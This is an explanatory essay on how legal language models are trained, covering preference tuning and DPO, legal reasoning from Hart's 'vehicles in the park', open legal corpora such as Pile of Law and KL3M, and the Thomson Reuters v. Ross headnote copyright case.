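# Language models for legal work: training data, expert annotation, and whether preference tuning can capture legal reasoning

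## How a legal language model is made, and what legal reasoning asks of it

A legal language model is a general-purpose language model that developers have trained further on statutes, court decisions, contracts, and lawyers' judgements about which answers are good. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lawyers use these models to search for sources, review contracts, and estimate how a court might rule.

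Legal language models predate today's chatbots. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023) surveys those built after 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The most common starting point was BERT, which learned by filling in masked words. BERT could take in at most 512 tokens at once, about a page, which is awkward for judgments that run to dozens of pages. A later design, Longformer, raised the limit to 4,096. Researchers built separate models for law because legal writing has its own terms, a formal syntax, and meanings that depend on specialist knowledge. These differences are large enough that many treat it as a "sublanguage".

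### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a network on an enormous body of general text. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will most likely complete with "time". The network learns grammar, facts and styles of argument this way, but it also learns errors, because the procedure has no separate signal for whether a text is true or a statute is still in force.

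Continued pretraining extends the same training with text from one field, here law. The model learns how judgments are structured, which phrases go with which doctrines, and a good deal of legal content. Developers often mix in some general text, because long training on one kind of text can weaken the model's other abilities. The resulting model still only continues text, so if given a client's question, it may well produce more questions of the same kind.

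Instruction tuning deals with that by training the model on example requests, each paired with a good answer for it to learn to produce. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that models trained this way also cope better with instructions outside the training set. Good answers are hard to supply in law because lawyers have to write them. Rafailov and colleagues also observe that comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. This is much of the appeal of the next stage.

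In preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The method turns a lawyer's judgement into a number, and developers use these preference pairs to train the model to favour the kinds of answer that raters chose.

### How a preference becomes a training signal

Most preference tuning rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B on question $x$ depends on the difference between the two scores:

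$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so we expect raters to pick A about 73 times in 100.

Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a question leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The scores therefore rank answers against each other but don't set a threshold for correctness, so two wrong answers about the law still make a usable preference pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) adds that the formula gives the probability of a preference, not its extent. A rater's choice is recorded the same way whether the losing answer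 had a clumsy sentence or relied on a repealed statute.

Developers estimate the hidden scores with a reward model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the preferred answers in the collected pairs tend to score above the rejected ones. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a setup in which the reward model scores only complete answers, so one score covers both a sound citation and a bad inference drawn from it.

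The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it was trained on, and because without some restraint the output can collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

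Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does the job without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

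- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the answer that the rater preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ the answer that the rater rejected (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection of such triples.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$. The $\theta$ stands for its parameters, which training changes.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the instruction-tuned model.
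- $s(x,y)$ compares the two probabilities. It is zero if training has left the answer as probable as it was, positive if the answer has become more probable, and negative if less.
- $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the model to the reference. A larger value keeps it closer.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, $\log$ the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the collection. The minus sign makes a good fit to the raters' choices come out as a low loss.

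The derivation is short. The RLHF problem, reward minus penalty, has an exact solution: the best model takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

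The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which has far too many terms to compute. But it depends only on the question, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and holding single-turn conversations. None of these tasks involved legal questions. By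 November 2026, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) described DPO as the foundation of modern preference methods, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that its equivalence to RLHF depends on an implicit assumption.

Training on checkable rewards removes the rater, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Developers ask questions with a known correct result, such as which section of a statute governs a given set of facts, and a program compares the model's answer with an answer key and scores it 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. But the score covers only what the key contains, so a model that reaches the right section by a bad argument still gets the full reward.

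Unlike the stages described so far, retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. If a legislature amends a statute on Monday, a retrieval system can supply the new text on Tuesday, while a model without one keeps answering from its training data. Even with retrieval, the model needs legal reasoning to work out which of the documents governs the question.

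### Legal reasoning: no vehicles in the park

The standard small example comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a legal rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart almost certainly had *McBoyle v. United States* (1931) in mind when he mentioned aeroplanes. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines.

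Suppose a city council enacts Hart's rule as a by-law, and a warden fines a woman for riding a motor scooter through the park. The by-law counts against her because the council enacted it, whether or not it is sensible. Lawyers call this authority. Schauer (2008), in *Authority and Authorities*, calls it content-independence, meaning that an authoritative directive gets its force from its source. It resembles a parent's "Because I said so!" It differs from eating spinach because it is healthy, a reason that fails if spinach turns out not to be. Philosophers have long disputed whether such deference is rational, but Schauer leaves that question aside, since courts evidently do defer. Griffin (2019), in *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority*, says that lawyers perceive legal analysis without supporting authority as illegitimate.

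Caputo likens precedent to training data, since both are a record of the past that guides a new decision. The comparison is useful up to a point. One ruling from the highest court can displace a hundred from lower courts, but next-word training has no built-in way to rank sources by authority. It learns from the patterns in the text and how often they recur.

A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed point of law that later courts have to treat as part of the law. Unlike the by-law or a statute, it has no official wording. Only the ruling (the *ratio decidendi*) binds later courts, not the judge's side remarks, and readers have to reconstruct the ruling from the whole judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a famous case about a decomposing snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer, in which the court held the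 manufacturer liable to the person who fell ill. The ruling could be about drinks, consumables, or any article that can injure people if somebody makes it carelessly.

Later courts can also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. Suppose an appeal court upholds the scooter fine and rules that a machine with a motor that carries a person may not enter. That ruling also covers a man in a motorised wheelchair, but a later court can still hold that such a machine may enter if its rider cannot walk without it. On the Encyclopedia's account, the later court must keep the factors in the earlier ruling and add to them, and its narrower ruling must still support the earlier result. The wheelchair ruling meets both requirements, since the woman on the scooter could walk and would still have to pay the fine.

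The weight of a decision depends on where the court sits. A court must follow binding authority but may choose whether to follow persuasive authority, such as a treatise or a decision from another jurisdiction (the territory or court system of a different set of authorities). Schauer prefers the word "optional" to "persuasive", because a judge who is truly persuaded needs no authority. In Schauer's example, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York must follow the Second Circuit and the Supreme Court, but may ignore the Third Circuit, the neighbouring federal court in the Eastern District, and even New York's highest court. This holds for federal law; on a point of New York law, the state's highest court has the last word. So an opinion on scooters from a neighbouring city's court, however good, would not bind anyone in this park. In some legal systems, judges may read past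 cases for guidance but must justify a ruling from other legal materials, such as legislation.

Lawmakers can write a law as a rule or a standard. A rule, as *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines it, states a determinate result that follows from one or more triggering facts. For example, anyone who drives faster than 65 miles per hour has broken the speed limit. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable disturbance of other visitors" in a park, leaves the judge to weigh the circumstances. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while whoever judges the act decides the content of a standard afterwards. Rules typically take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. The difference matters for language models because an answer key is much easier to write for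 a speed limit than for reasonableness.

Hart distinguished a word's core of settled meaning, where nobody doubts that it applies, from a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and called this tendency of legal language to become uncertain at the edges its open texture. Under the by-law banning vehicles from the park, a car is a clear case, but somebody has to decide about roller skates. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged even the core, using the example of local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the by-law should keep the memorial out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. Schauer's reply seems right to me as a matter of logic: the example is puzzling only because the word "vehicle" already covers the truck,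 whereas a bed of poppies would have raised no puzzle. Wording and purpose can therefore conflict, and courts differ over which should win.

That disagreement leads into an older one about how judges decide cases. *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism* (Leiter, 2010) defines formalism as two claims. The first is that the legitimate legal reasons justify exactly one outcome, at least across a significant range of contested cases. The second is that a judge can reach that outcome without relying on morality or political philosophy. Leiter sets aside the view that judging is mechanical deduction, calling it "Vulgar Formalism", and nobody now defends it. Hart had already explained that deduction is not enough, because logic can show what follows if a scooter is a vehicle but cannot settle whether it is one.

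Legal realism, an American movement of the 1920s and 1930s, holds that considerations other than legal rules also shape decisions. *Law and Behavior* (2014), a review in the *Harvard Law Review*, identifies its central claim as the "indeterminacy thesis", which says that law generally does not constrain judges because it does not give them clear answers. Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, warns that most popular descriptions of realism, in which judges follow their own tastes and then pick a rule to justify the result, are inaccurate. On Leiter's reading, the realists mainly thought that judges respond to recurring types of facts. One of them, Herman Oliphant, noticed in 1928 that courts tended to enforce a promise not to compete when the seller of a business had made it, but to find a way around it when an employee had.

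Hart replied to the more extreme realists that they had spent too long in the penumbra, the borderline cases where a rule's application is unclear. Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, conceded that litigated cases are a skewed sample, related to the mass of disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is to normal life. People seldom go to court over whether a car is a vehicle. Training data drawn from court decisions has the same skew, with many borderline cases, such as whether a scooter is a vehicle, and few clear ones.

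Llewellyn wrote in 1930 that rules matter so far as they help people predict what judges will do, and that otherwise they are "pretty playthings". He withdrew this as "unhappy words" in the book's second edition, because one function of law is to guide and control the officials themselves. Predicting a ruling doesn't help the judge who has to decide how to rule. Unlike prediction, normative reasoning, in the sense that matters for legal models, means showing that authority and principle require a result, or at least justify it.

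In the case of the man in the wheelchair, one answer might predict that he will be let off because the local judge has let off nine of the last ten wheelchair users. That prediction may be excellent. Another answer might be warm and well organised and tell him not to worry, and most readers may like it best. Neither gives a reason why he is entitled to enter. To give one, somebody has to cite the by-law, state the scooter ruling, say whether it binds this court, and show that the difference between the cases is legally relevant. The three kinds of answer will often agree on the result, so it is hard to tell from results alone what a model has learned.

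Anyone who wants to build such a model has to work out what data it needs, given that legal texts differ in rank, place and date, and that lawyers' explanations of them are scarce and expensive. They also have to work out what the model can learn from preferences. A preference pair records that a rater chose one answer over another, but not why. The rater may have chosen it because the authorities supported it or because it read well, and it is disputed whether training on such choices can teach a model legal reasoning at all.

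## Open collections of legal text: Pile of Law, MultiLegalPile and KL3M

Continued pretraining takes billions of words of legal text, and much legal text is hard to obtain. US court records are mostly public, but they sit in many separate databases. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues note in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (2025) that the operators of paid databases such as PACER, the federal courts' records system, have little incentive to make bulk downloads easy. Some courts publish clean digital files, while others with small technology budgets publish scans of badly printed pages.

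Much legal writing never becomes public. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so letters of advice, internal memos and drafts stay in firms' files. Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *MultiLegalPile* that contracts may make up most legal text, yet contracts are less than 10% of their corpus. This matters for reasoning as well as coverage, because the public records used to train models include few advice memos, in which lawyers explain why one authority governs a client's problem and another doesn't.

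### What the three corpora contain

In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) set out to solve two problems. Nobody had released a large open corpus for training legal models, and developers of general models had no principled way to decide which private or offensive material to leave out. Their corpus holds about 256GB of text, or 30 billion words, from 35 sources. Well over half is US court opinions and filings from CourtListener, a free online archive. The rest includes contracts, statutes, regulations, congressional hearings, the world's constitutions and about 185,000 letters and other papers of the American founders.

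The text is mainly English and about 99% American, with some Canadian and European material. One reason for the high American share is that BAILII, the main free archive of British and Irish judgments, forbids users to store its pages. The compilation is licensed under CC BY-NC-SA, a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. Most of the underlying documents are in the public domain.

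Official sources rarely answer an ordinary person's question in plain English, so the team added about 147,000 threads from two legal forums on Reddit. To limit bad advice, they kept only threads in which at least one answer had more than eight net upvotes. However, few of the readers who upvoted an answer will have checked the law, so a popular answer may still be wrong.

Henderson and colleagues also trained a BERT model on the corpus and tested it on CaseHOLD, in which a model picks the correct statement of a US case's ruling from five options. Their model scored 75.0, above a general BERT (71.3) but below a model trained on a smaller collection of case law alone (78.5).

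MultiLegalPile dealt with the dominance of English. It has 689GB of text in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions, in four parts:

- Pile of Law itself, in an updated version (292GB)
- European Union legal documents (179GB)
- statutes and judgments that the team gathered from national sources (112GB)
- legal pages from mC4, a huge multilingual crawl of the web (106GB).

Niklaus and colleagues found the web pages by searching for citation patterns such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8". In their first attempt, only 4 of the 20 English pages they checked contained legal text. After they tightened the patterns, 17 of 20 did. About one page in a thousand of the whole crawl contained legal text, which is why general web data teaches a model so little law.

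The language of a text in this corpus does not reliably indicate its jurisdiction. In the national part, every Italian judgment and statute comes from Switzerland, and every Portuguese judgment comes from Brazil. A model trained on it could answer a question from Italy in good Italian but apply Swiss law. The team then continued pretraining an existing multilingual model. Versions specialised in one language beat the general model of the same size in 21 of 24 languages, but the best multilingual version scored 59.5 overall on a legal benchmark, only slightly above the large general model's 59.3.

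In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) set out to build a corpus that companies could use without fear of a lawsuit. KL3M, originally the Kelvin Legal Large Language Model Dataset, has more than 132 million documents from US federal and state bodies, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Most are in English, though the EU material is in several languages. The team reports 16 sources, but the paper's tables list 15. They estimate the total at about 1.35 trillion tokens and release the data under CC BY, a licence that requires only credit.

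Company filings with the US securities regulator (the EDGAR database) supply 72% of the corpus's tokens. Published US case law supplies about 1%, and the United States Code, the body of federal statutes, supplies about one token in 19,000. A developer who sampled each source in proportion to its size would therefore train mainly on company reports.

Niklaus and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem, since American English made up about half of their corpus. They smoothed the distribution by raising each source's share to a power below one and rescaling the results. If one source has 99% of the text and another has 1%, an exponent of one half raises the smaller source's share of the training samples to $\sqrt{1}/(\sqrt{1}+\sqrt{99})$, or about 9%.

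### What courts leave out of their own records

Henderson and colleagues checked five major general pretraining datasets and found that none had a filter for sensitive personal information. Courts have had to decide what to publish about people for much longer than dataset builders have, and Henderson and colleagues treat court practice as a guide. Courts in nearly all the legal systems they compared hide children's names, and none normally publish birth dates, identity numbers or bank account numbers. But American, Canadian and Chinese courts usually name the parties to a civil case, while German courts remove all identifying details from judgments.

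Privacy rules also depend on context. American courts generally let people who allege sexual assault sue under a pseudonym, and the US Board of Veterans' Appeals removes personal identifiers from its decisions. Some rules apply even when the information is already public. For example, a US federal court filing may not give a person's full birth date, even if anyone can look it up elsewhere.

Henderson and colleagues conclude that developers should always remove the details in the agreed minimum, remove at least what US court rules require, and decide the rest by context. To test whether a model could learn that context, they used published decisions of the US immigration appeals board, which identify some applicants by full name and others only by initials. They hid the references to the applicant and trained a small model to predict from each paragraph which form the board had used. Its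 F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 80%.

They then took short biographies from another dataset and added one sentence to each. A sentence about seeking asylum or suffering torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, and a sentence about a criminal offence made it less likely. Federal regulations make much the same distinction. The experiment shows that a model can learn this pattern, but a score of 80% is too low for a filter that runs without human checks, because one missed name can expose a refugee.

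Removing too much information also does harm. Common-law judgments cite authorities by name, as in "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote", and if the names are masked, readers cannot tell which case the judge relied on. The team therefore left most of the text intact, checked it for social security numbers and set up a way for people to request removal.

Offensive language raises a similar difficulty. Lawyers and judges may quote slurs, but professional rules forbid them to use slurs themselves, and automatic filters handle this distinction badly. Henderson and colleagues tested four filters on a sentence from *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Supreme Court quoted a ban on interracial marriage in order to strike it down, and on the statement in *Dred Scott* (1857) that descendants of enslaved Africans were not citizens. If text scoring above 0.5 were deleted, all four filters would remove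 the *Loving* sentence, but only one would remove the *Dred Scott* statement.

### How KL3M clears a document for use

Most developers who train on copyrighted text without permission rely on fair use, a US defence that courts decide case by case. It failed in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a dispute over the Westlaw database's summaries of cases. Bommarito and colleagues describe a risk that gets less attention, which is that a website's terms may forbid copying or AI training, and the owner may be able to sue for breach of contract even where copyright law would allow the use. Scholars dispute whether copyright law should override such terms, but Bommarito and colleagues cite a survey of 279 cases that found US courts mostly let the contract claims stand.

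KL3M's procedure asks three questions about each source, in this order, and accepts the source at the first yes:

1. Was the text free of copyright when its author wrote it? US law gives no copyright in works of the federal government. Under the "government edicts" doctrine, which goes back to *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), statutes and judicial decisions have none either.
2. Has it entered the public domain since? The copyright may have expired, or the owner may have given it up. The project uses the 1910 edition of Black's Law Dictionary for this reason.
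3. Does the licence leave developers free enough? It must allow commercial use and adapted versions, must not forbid machine learning, and must not force the resulting model onto the same licence. Any duty to credit the author must be practical.

A judgment upholding the fine on the scooter rider from the previous section would pass immediately, but a Wikipedia article about the case would fail all three tests. The article's licence requires credit to the contributors and requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, and the Wikimedia Foundation told the team that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Pile of Law and MultiLegalPile would also fail as compilations, because their licences bar commercial use. Niklaus and colleagues have since released a version of MultiLegalPile restricted to data licensed for commercial use, with its own *Dataset Card for MultiLegalPile*.

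The procedure is much clearer than a general appeal to fair use, but some of its conclusions are debatable. The team infers its right to use the EDGAR filings, nearly three quarters of the tokens, from securities law and the database's terms. Henderson and colleagues listed the licence of the EDGAR contracts in their own collection as unknown. KL3M also includes British legislation under the Open Government Licence, although the team objects in the same paper that this licence restricts computational analysis.

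The copyright status of court filings is also doubtful. Private lawyers write many of them, so the rule about federal government works doesn't cover those filings, and an archive that dedicates its collection to the public can give up only its own rights.

### Cleaning the text

Once the developers have lawful copies, they have to turn them into plain text. For scans, this requires optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies the letters in an image. Koenecke and colleagues point out that legal documents add further difficulties. Many filings, for example, have line numbers in the margin, which OCR can mix into the text, as in "the tenant shall 14 vacate the premises within 15 thirty days". A lawyer would ignore the 14 and 15, but next-word training can't separate them from the deadline.

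A program can remove line numbers by deleting numbers that rise by one with each line and restart on each page. It should keep section and paragraph numbers, because lawyers use them to cite authority. Trial transcripts need further checks, since faulty extraction can split a prosecutor's statement and attribute part of it to someone else. KL3M links each original file to its extracted text and to the version used for training, so developers can repeat the extraction when the software improves.

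Near-duplicates come next. The same judgment may appear in several archives, and lawyers reuse contract templates thousands of times. A common way to find such copies, which the builders of several general datasets used, is MinHash. Take two short clauses:

- The tenant shall pay rent on the first day.
- The tenant shall pay rent on the fifth day.

Each clause has nine words, so it has seven overlapping runs of three words ("the tenant shall", "tenant shall pay" and so on). The clauses share five of the nine different runs they contain between them, so their similarity is 5/9, or about 0.56. Comparing every pair of documents in full would take far too long. MinHash instead assigns each run a random-looking number and keeps only the lowest number for each document. Each of the nine runs is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the two clauses have the same lowest number exactly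 when that run is one of the five they share, so the chance of a match is 5/9. Repeating this with 100 different numberings gives about 56 matches, which is a good estimate of the similarity and takes little computation.

Choosing a similarity threshold is risky with legal text. Two 1,000-word statutes that differ by one word in the middle have a similarity of 995/1,001, or more than 0.99, if no run repeats. They would count as copies under any ordinary threshold. But the changed word might be "may" in the old version and "must" in the amended one, and a program that does not check dates could delete the current law and keep the old. Niklaus and colleagues did not deduplicate their corpus. They acknowledged that their web pages might repeat other parts of it, and cited research suggesting that up to four passes over the same data do little harm.

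Filtering by perplexity removes text that looks garbled. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage:

$$\text{PP} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If a three-token passage has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 64 and the perplexity is its cube root, 4. If bad OCR has produced "tbe tcnant sball" and the model assigns each token a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. Developers train a small model on clean legal text, score every passage with it and drop those above a cut-off. They need to choose the cut-off carefully, because an accurately transcribed judgment from 1820 or a statute full of chemical names may also score high.

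For the same purpose, KL3M uses measures that need less computation. One compares features such as line length, punctuation and repetition with typical values from good legal sources. Another compares how often common words and formatting marks occur. Legal text is a sensible benchmark because rules designed for ordinary web pages can work poorly on legal documents. The filters for the web dataset C4, for example, counted curly brackets as a sign of poor quality.

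### Law that is no longer in force

None of these steps removes outdated law, because a repealed statute is usually well printed, unique and easy for a legal model to predict. An overruled judgment has the same form and tone as a valid one. For example, the Fourteenth Amendment overrode the ruling on citizenship in *Dred Scott* in 1868, but a reader can't learn that from the text of the opinion.

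Suppose the city council repeals its by-law on vehicles in the park and replaces it with one that allows scooters. The corpus may still contain the old by-law and forty judgments that quote it, but include the new by-law only once. Next-word training will then tend to make the old wording more probable, because courts had longer to quote it.

Developers could correct for this if each document came with its date, court, jurisdiction and current status. Koenecke and colleagues call such information critical, because a case that matches a question closely is worth little if a later ruling has overturned it. The three corpora record it as follows:

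| Corpus | Date | Court | Jurisdiction | Current validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | Creation date if the source gave one, sometimes wrong | No field | No field, though the source often implies it | No field |
| MultiLegalPile | None documented | None documented | Yes, in the arrangement of the files | None documented |
| KL3M | Only if the source supplied it | Only if the source supplied it | No standard field, though the source often implies it | No standard field |

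The *Dataset Card for Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) lists four fields: the text, a creation time, a download time and a web address. For CourtListener opinions, the creation time is when somebody uploaded the opinion to the archive, so a judgment from 1925 could carry a date in the 2010s. A developer can look up the real date at the web address, but would have to do so for millions of opinions. The section of Niklaus and colleagues' *Dataset Card for MultiLegalPile* that should describe the fields is blank.

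KL3M preserves whatever descriptive information came with the original file, which is detailed for some government publications. Bommarito and colleagues leave keeping models up to date with changing law to future work.

Deleting outdated documents would be a poor solution even with complete records. A judgment that overrules an earlier case makes little sense without that case, and lawyers often need the law as it stood when a contract was signed. Putting the date, court and status at the top of each document would be better, because the model could learn to connect them with the text. Koenecke and colleagues say that managing this information takes persistence, coordination and attention to detail but isn't intrinsically difficult. The status labels also go out of date, since a court can overrule a case after somebody has marked it as valid.

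Pile of Law and MultiLegalPile are now mainly of historical interest as finished datasets, though later projects can still draw on their sources. Henderson and colleagues last made a large update to Pile of Law in January 2023, when they refreshed the court opinions and added material such as patent office decisions. KL3M extended the approach to a much larger scale and to commercial use.

*Open US Law*, a newer dataset from the company Vaquill, tracks versions more carefully. It includes each section of law once and links every record to an official publisher, and Vaquill releases a new snapshot every quarter. Developers can then say which version of a statute their model was trained on. They still have to check the case law separately, because a court can strike down a section without changing its text.

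## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: who owns lawyers' annotations of the law

Open collections can supply millions of judgments, but a judgment doesn't come with a list of the questions it answers. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that grew out of a student project at the University of Toronto, wanted to build a search engine that would take a legal question in plain English and return the passages from court opinions that answered it. Ross had about ten million opinions, all free of copyright, but no examples to teach a program what counts as an answer.

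Thomson Reuters, a competitor of Ross, owns Westlaw, a legal research platform that contains lawyers' summaries of the points decided in each case. Ross asked for a licence and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then bought training examples from a contractor whose lawyers had used Westlaw to write them, and Thomson Reuters sued. Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled against Ross. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

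### How the contractors built the training data

A headnote is a short summary of one point of law in a judicial opinion. Westlaw displays the headnotes above the opinion, and each links to the passage it summarises. Westlaw files its headnotes, about 28 million in total, by topic under the Key Number System. For an opinion upholding the fine on the scooter rider in the park, one headnote might read: "A motor scooter is a vehicle within the meaning of a by-law barring vehicles from a public park."

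Thomson Reuters's editors write headnotes to precise guidelines, as Montgomery-Reeves explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit's opinion. A headnote should be clear and concise, include only the essential facts, and stay within 800 characters where possible. Editors generally follow the court's language, because accuracy is paramount, but the headnote must make sense to somebody who doesn't have the opinion. It states the point of law without the court's reasoning for it. A model trained on licensed headnotes could therefore learn which proposition a passage supports, but the headnotes wouldn't explain why the court accepted that proposition.

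Ross's contractor, LegalEase Solutions, and a subcontractor, Morae Global, wrote about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, with a label on every passage:

- "great" if it answered the question completely
- "good" if it mostly did
- "topical" if it did so only in part
- "irrelevant" if it did not answer the question at all.

Every memo needed at least one passage of each kind. The drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, because they gave "an easy way" to frame one. A drafter could turn the scooter headnote into a question just by writing "Is a motor scooter a vehicle...?" The great passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the question and its best answer often both drew on the work of Westlaw's editors.

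The labels also rank the passages. Four passages with four different labels give six preference pairs, so 25,000 memos contain at least 150,000. But a model trained on these pairs would learn about relevance, not authority. A passage from an overruled judgment could be labelled great if it answered the question completely, because none of the four definitions depends on whether the case is good law or binds the court in question.

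### From 21,787 headnotes to 2,243

Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. It asked for summary judgment on two batches of them. A judge can grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, only if no reasonable jury could find otherwise. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), left the first batch of 5,367 for trial. Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross conceded the point by leaving these headnotes off a list of near-verbatim quotations from opinions. Bibas replied that the omission was not evidence of whether the memo questions had copied the headnotes.

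For the second batch of 2,830 headnotes, the evidence came from Ross's own expert. She had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes, and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas treated this as a concession but still compared each question with its headnote and its opinion. The drafters could have taken a question from either source, and only copying from the headnote would infringe. If the wording of a question was close to the headnote and far from the opinion, the drafter had almost certainly worked from the headnote.

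Bibas illustrated the comparison with an invented example because the real headnotes and questions are under seal. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), its leading case on originality, the Supreme Court defined an original work as one that its author created independently and with some minimal creativity. The invented headnote shortens the Court's sentence, and the invented question repeats the headnote with "Does" at the front.

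Bibas found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the other 587 in the batch for trial, along with the headnotes outside it. LegalEase had instructed its lawyers in a guide not to copy and paste headnotes into their questions, but this evidently did not prevent close copying. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what the contractors had done.

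Bibas chose headnotes whose wording differed from the court's, because copying could be proved for those. The 2,243 headnotes he chose therefore probably contain more of the editors' own expression than a random sample from Westlaw would.

### Is a summary of the law an original work?

US copyright protects only original works, but the threshold is very low. A "creative spark" is enough, however little effort the work took. In 2023 Bibas thought that a headnote's originality depended on how much it overlapped with the opinion, and he left the question to a jury. In 2025 he changed his mind and compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a work by choosing which parts of a block of marble to cut away. On this view, even a headnote that quotes the court word for word is original, because the editor chose which words to quote.

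Ross objected, according to Law360, that this makes a sentence free to copy inside an opinion but somebody's property once an editor lifts it out. I think that's a serious problem for the sculptor analogy, because anybody can read the sentence in the opinion, whereas nobody could see the figure in the block before the sculptor carved it.

The Third Circuit ruled more narrowly than Bibas. It held that the 2,243 headnotes were original because someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court expressly left open whether a headnote that quotes an opinion verbatim would be original, since none of the 2,243 did so.

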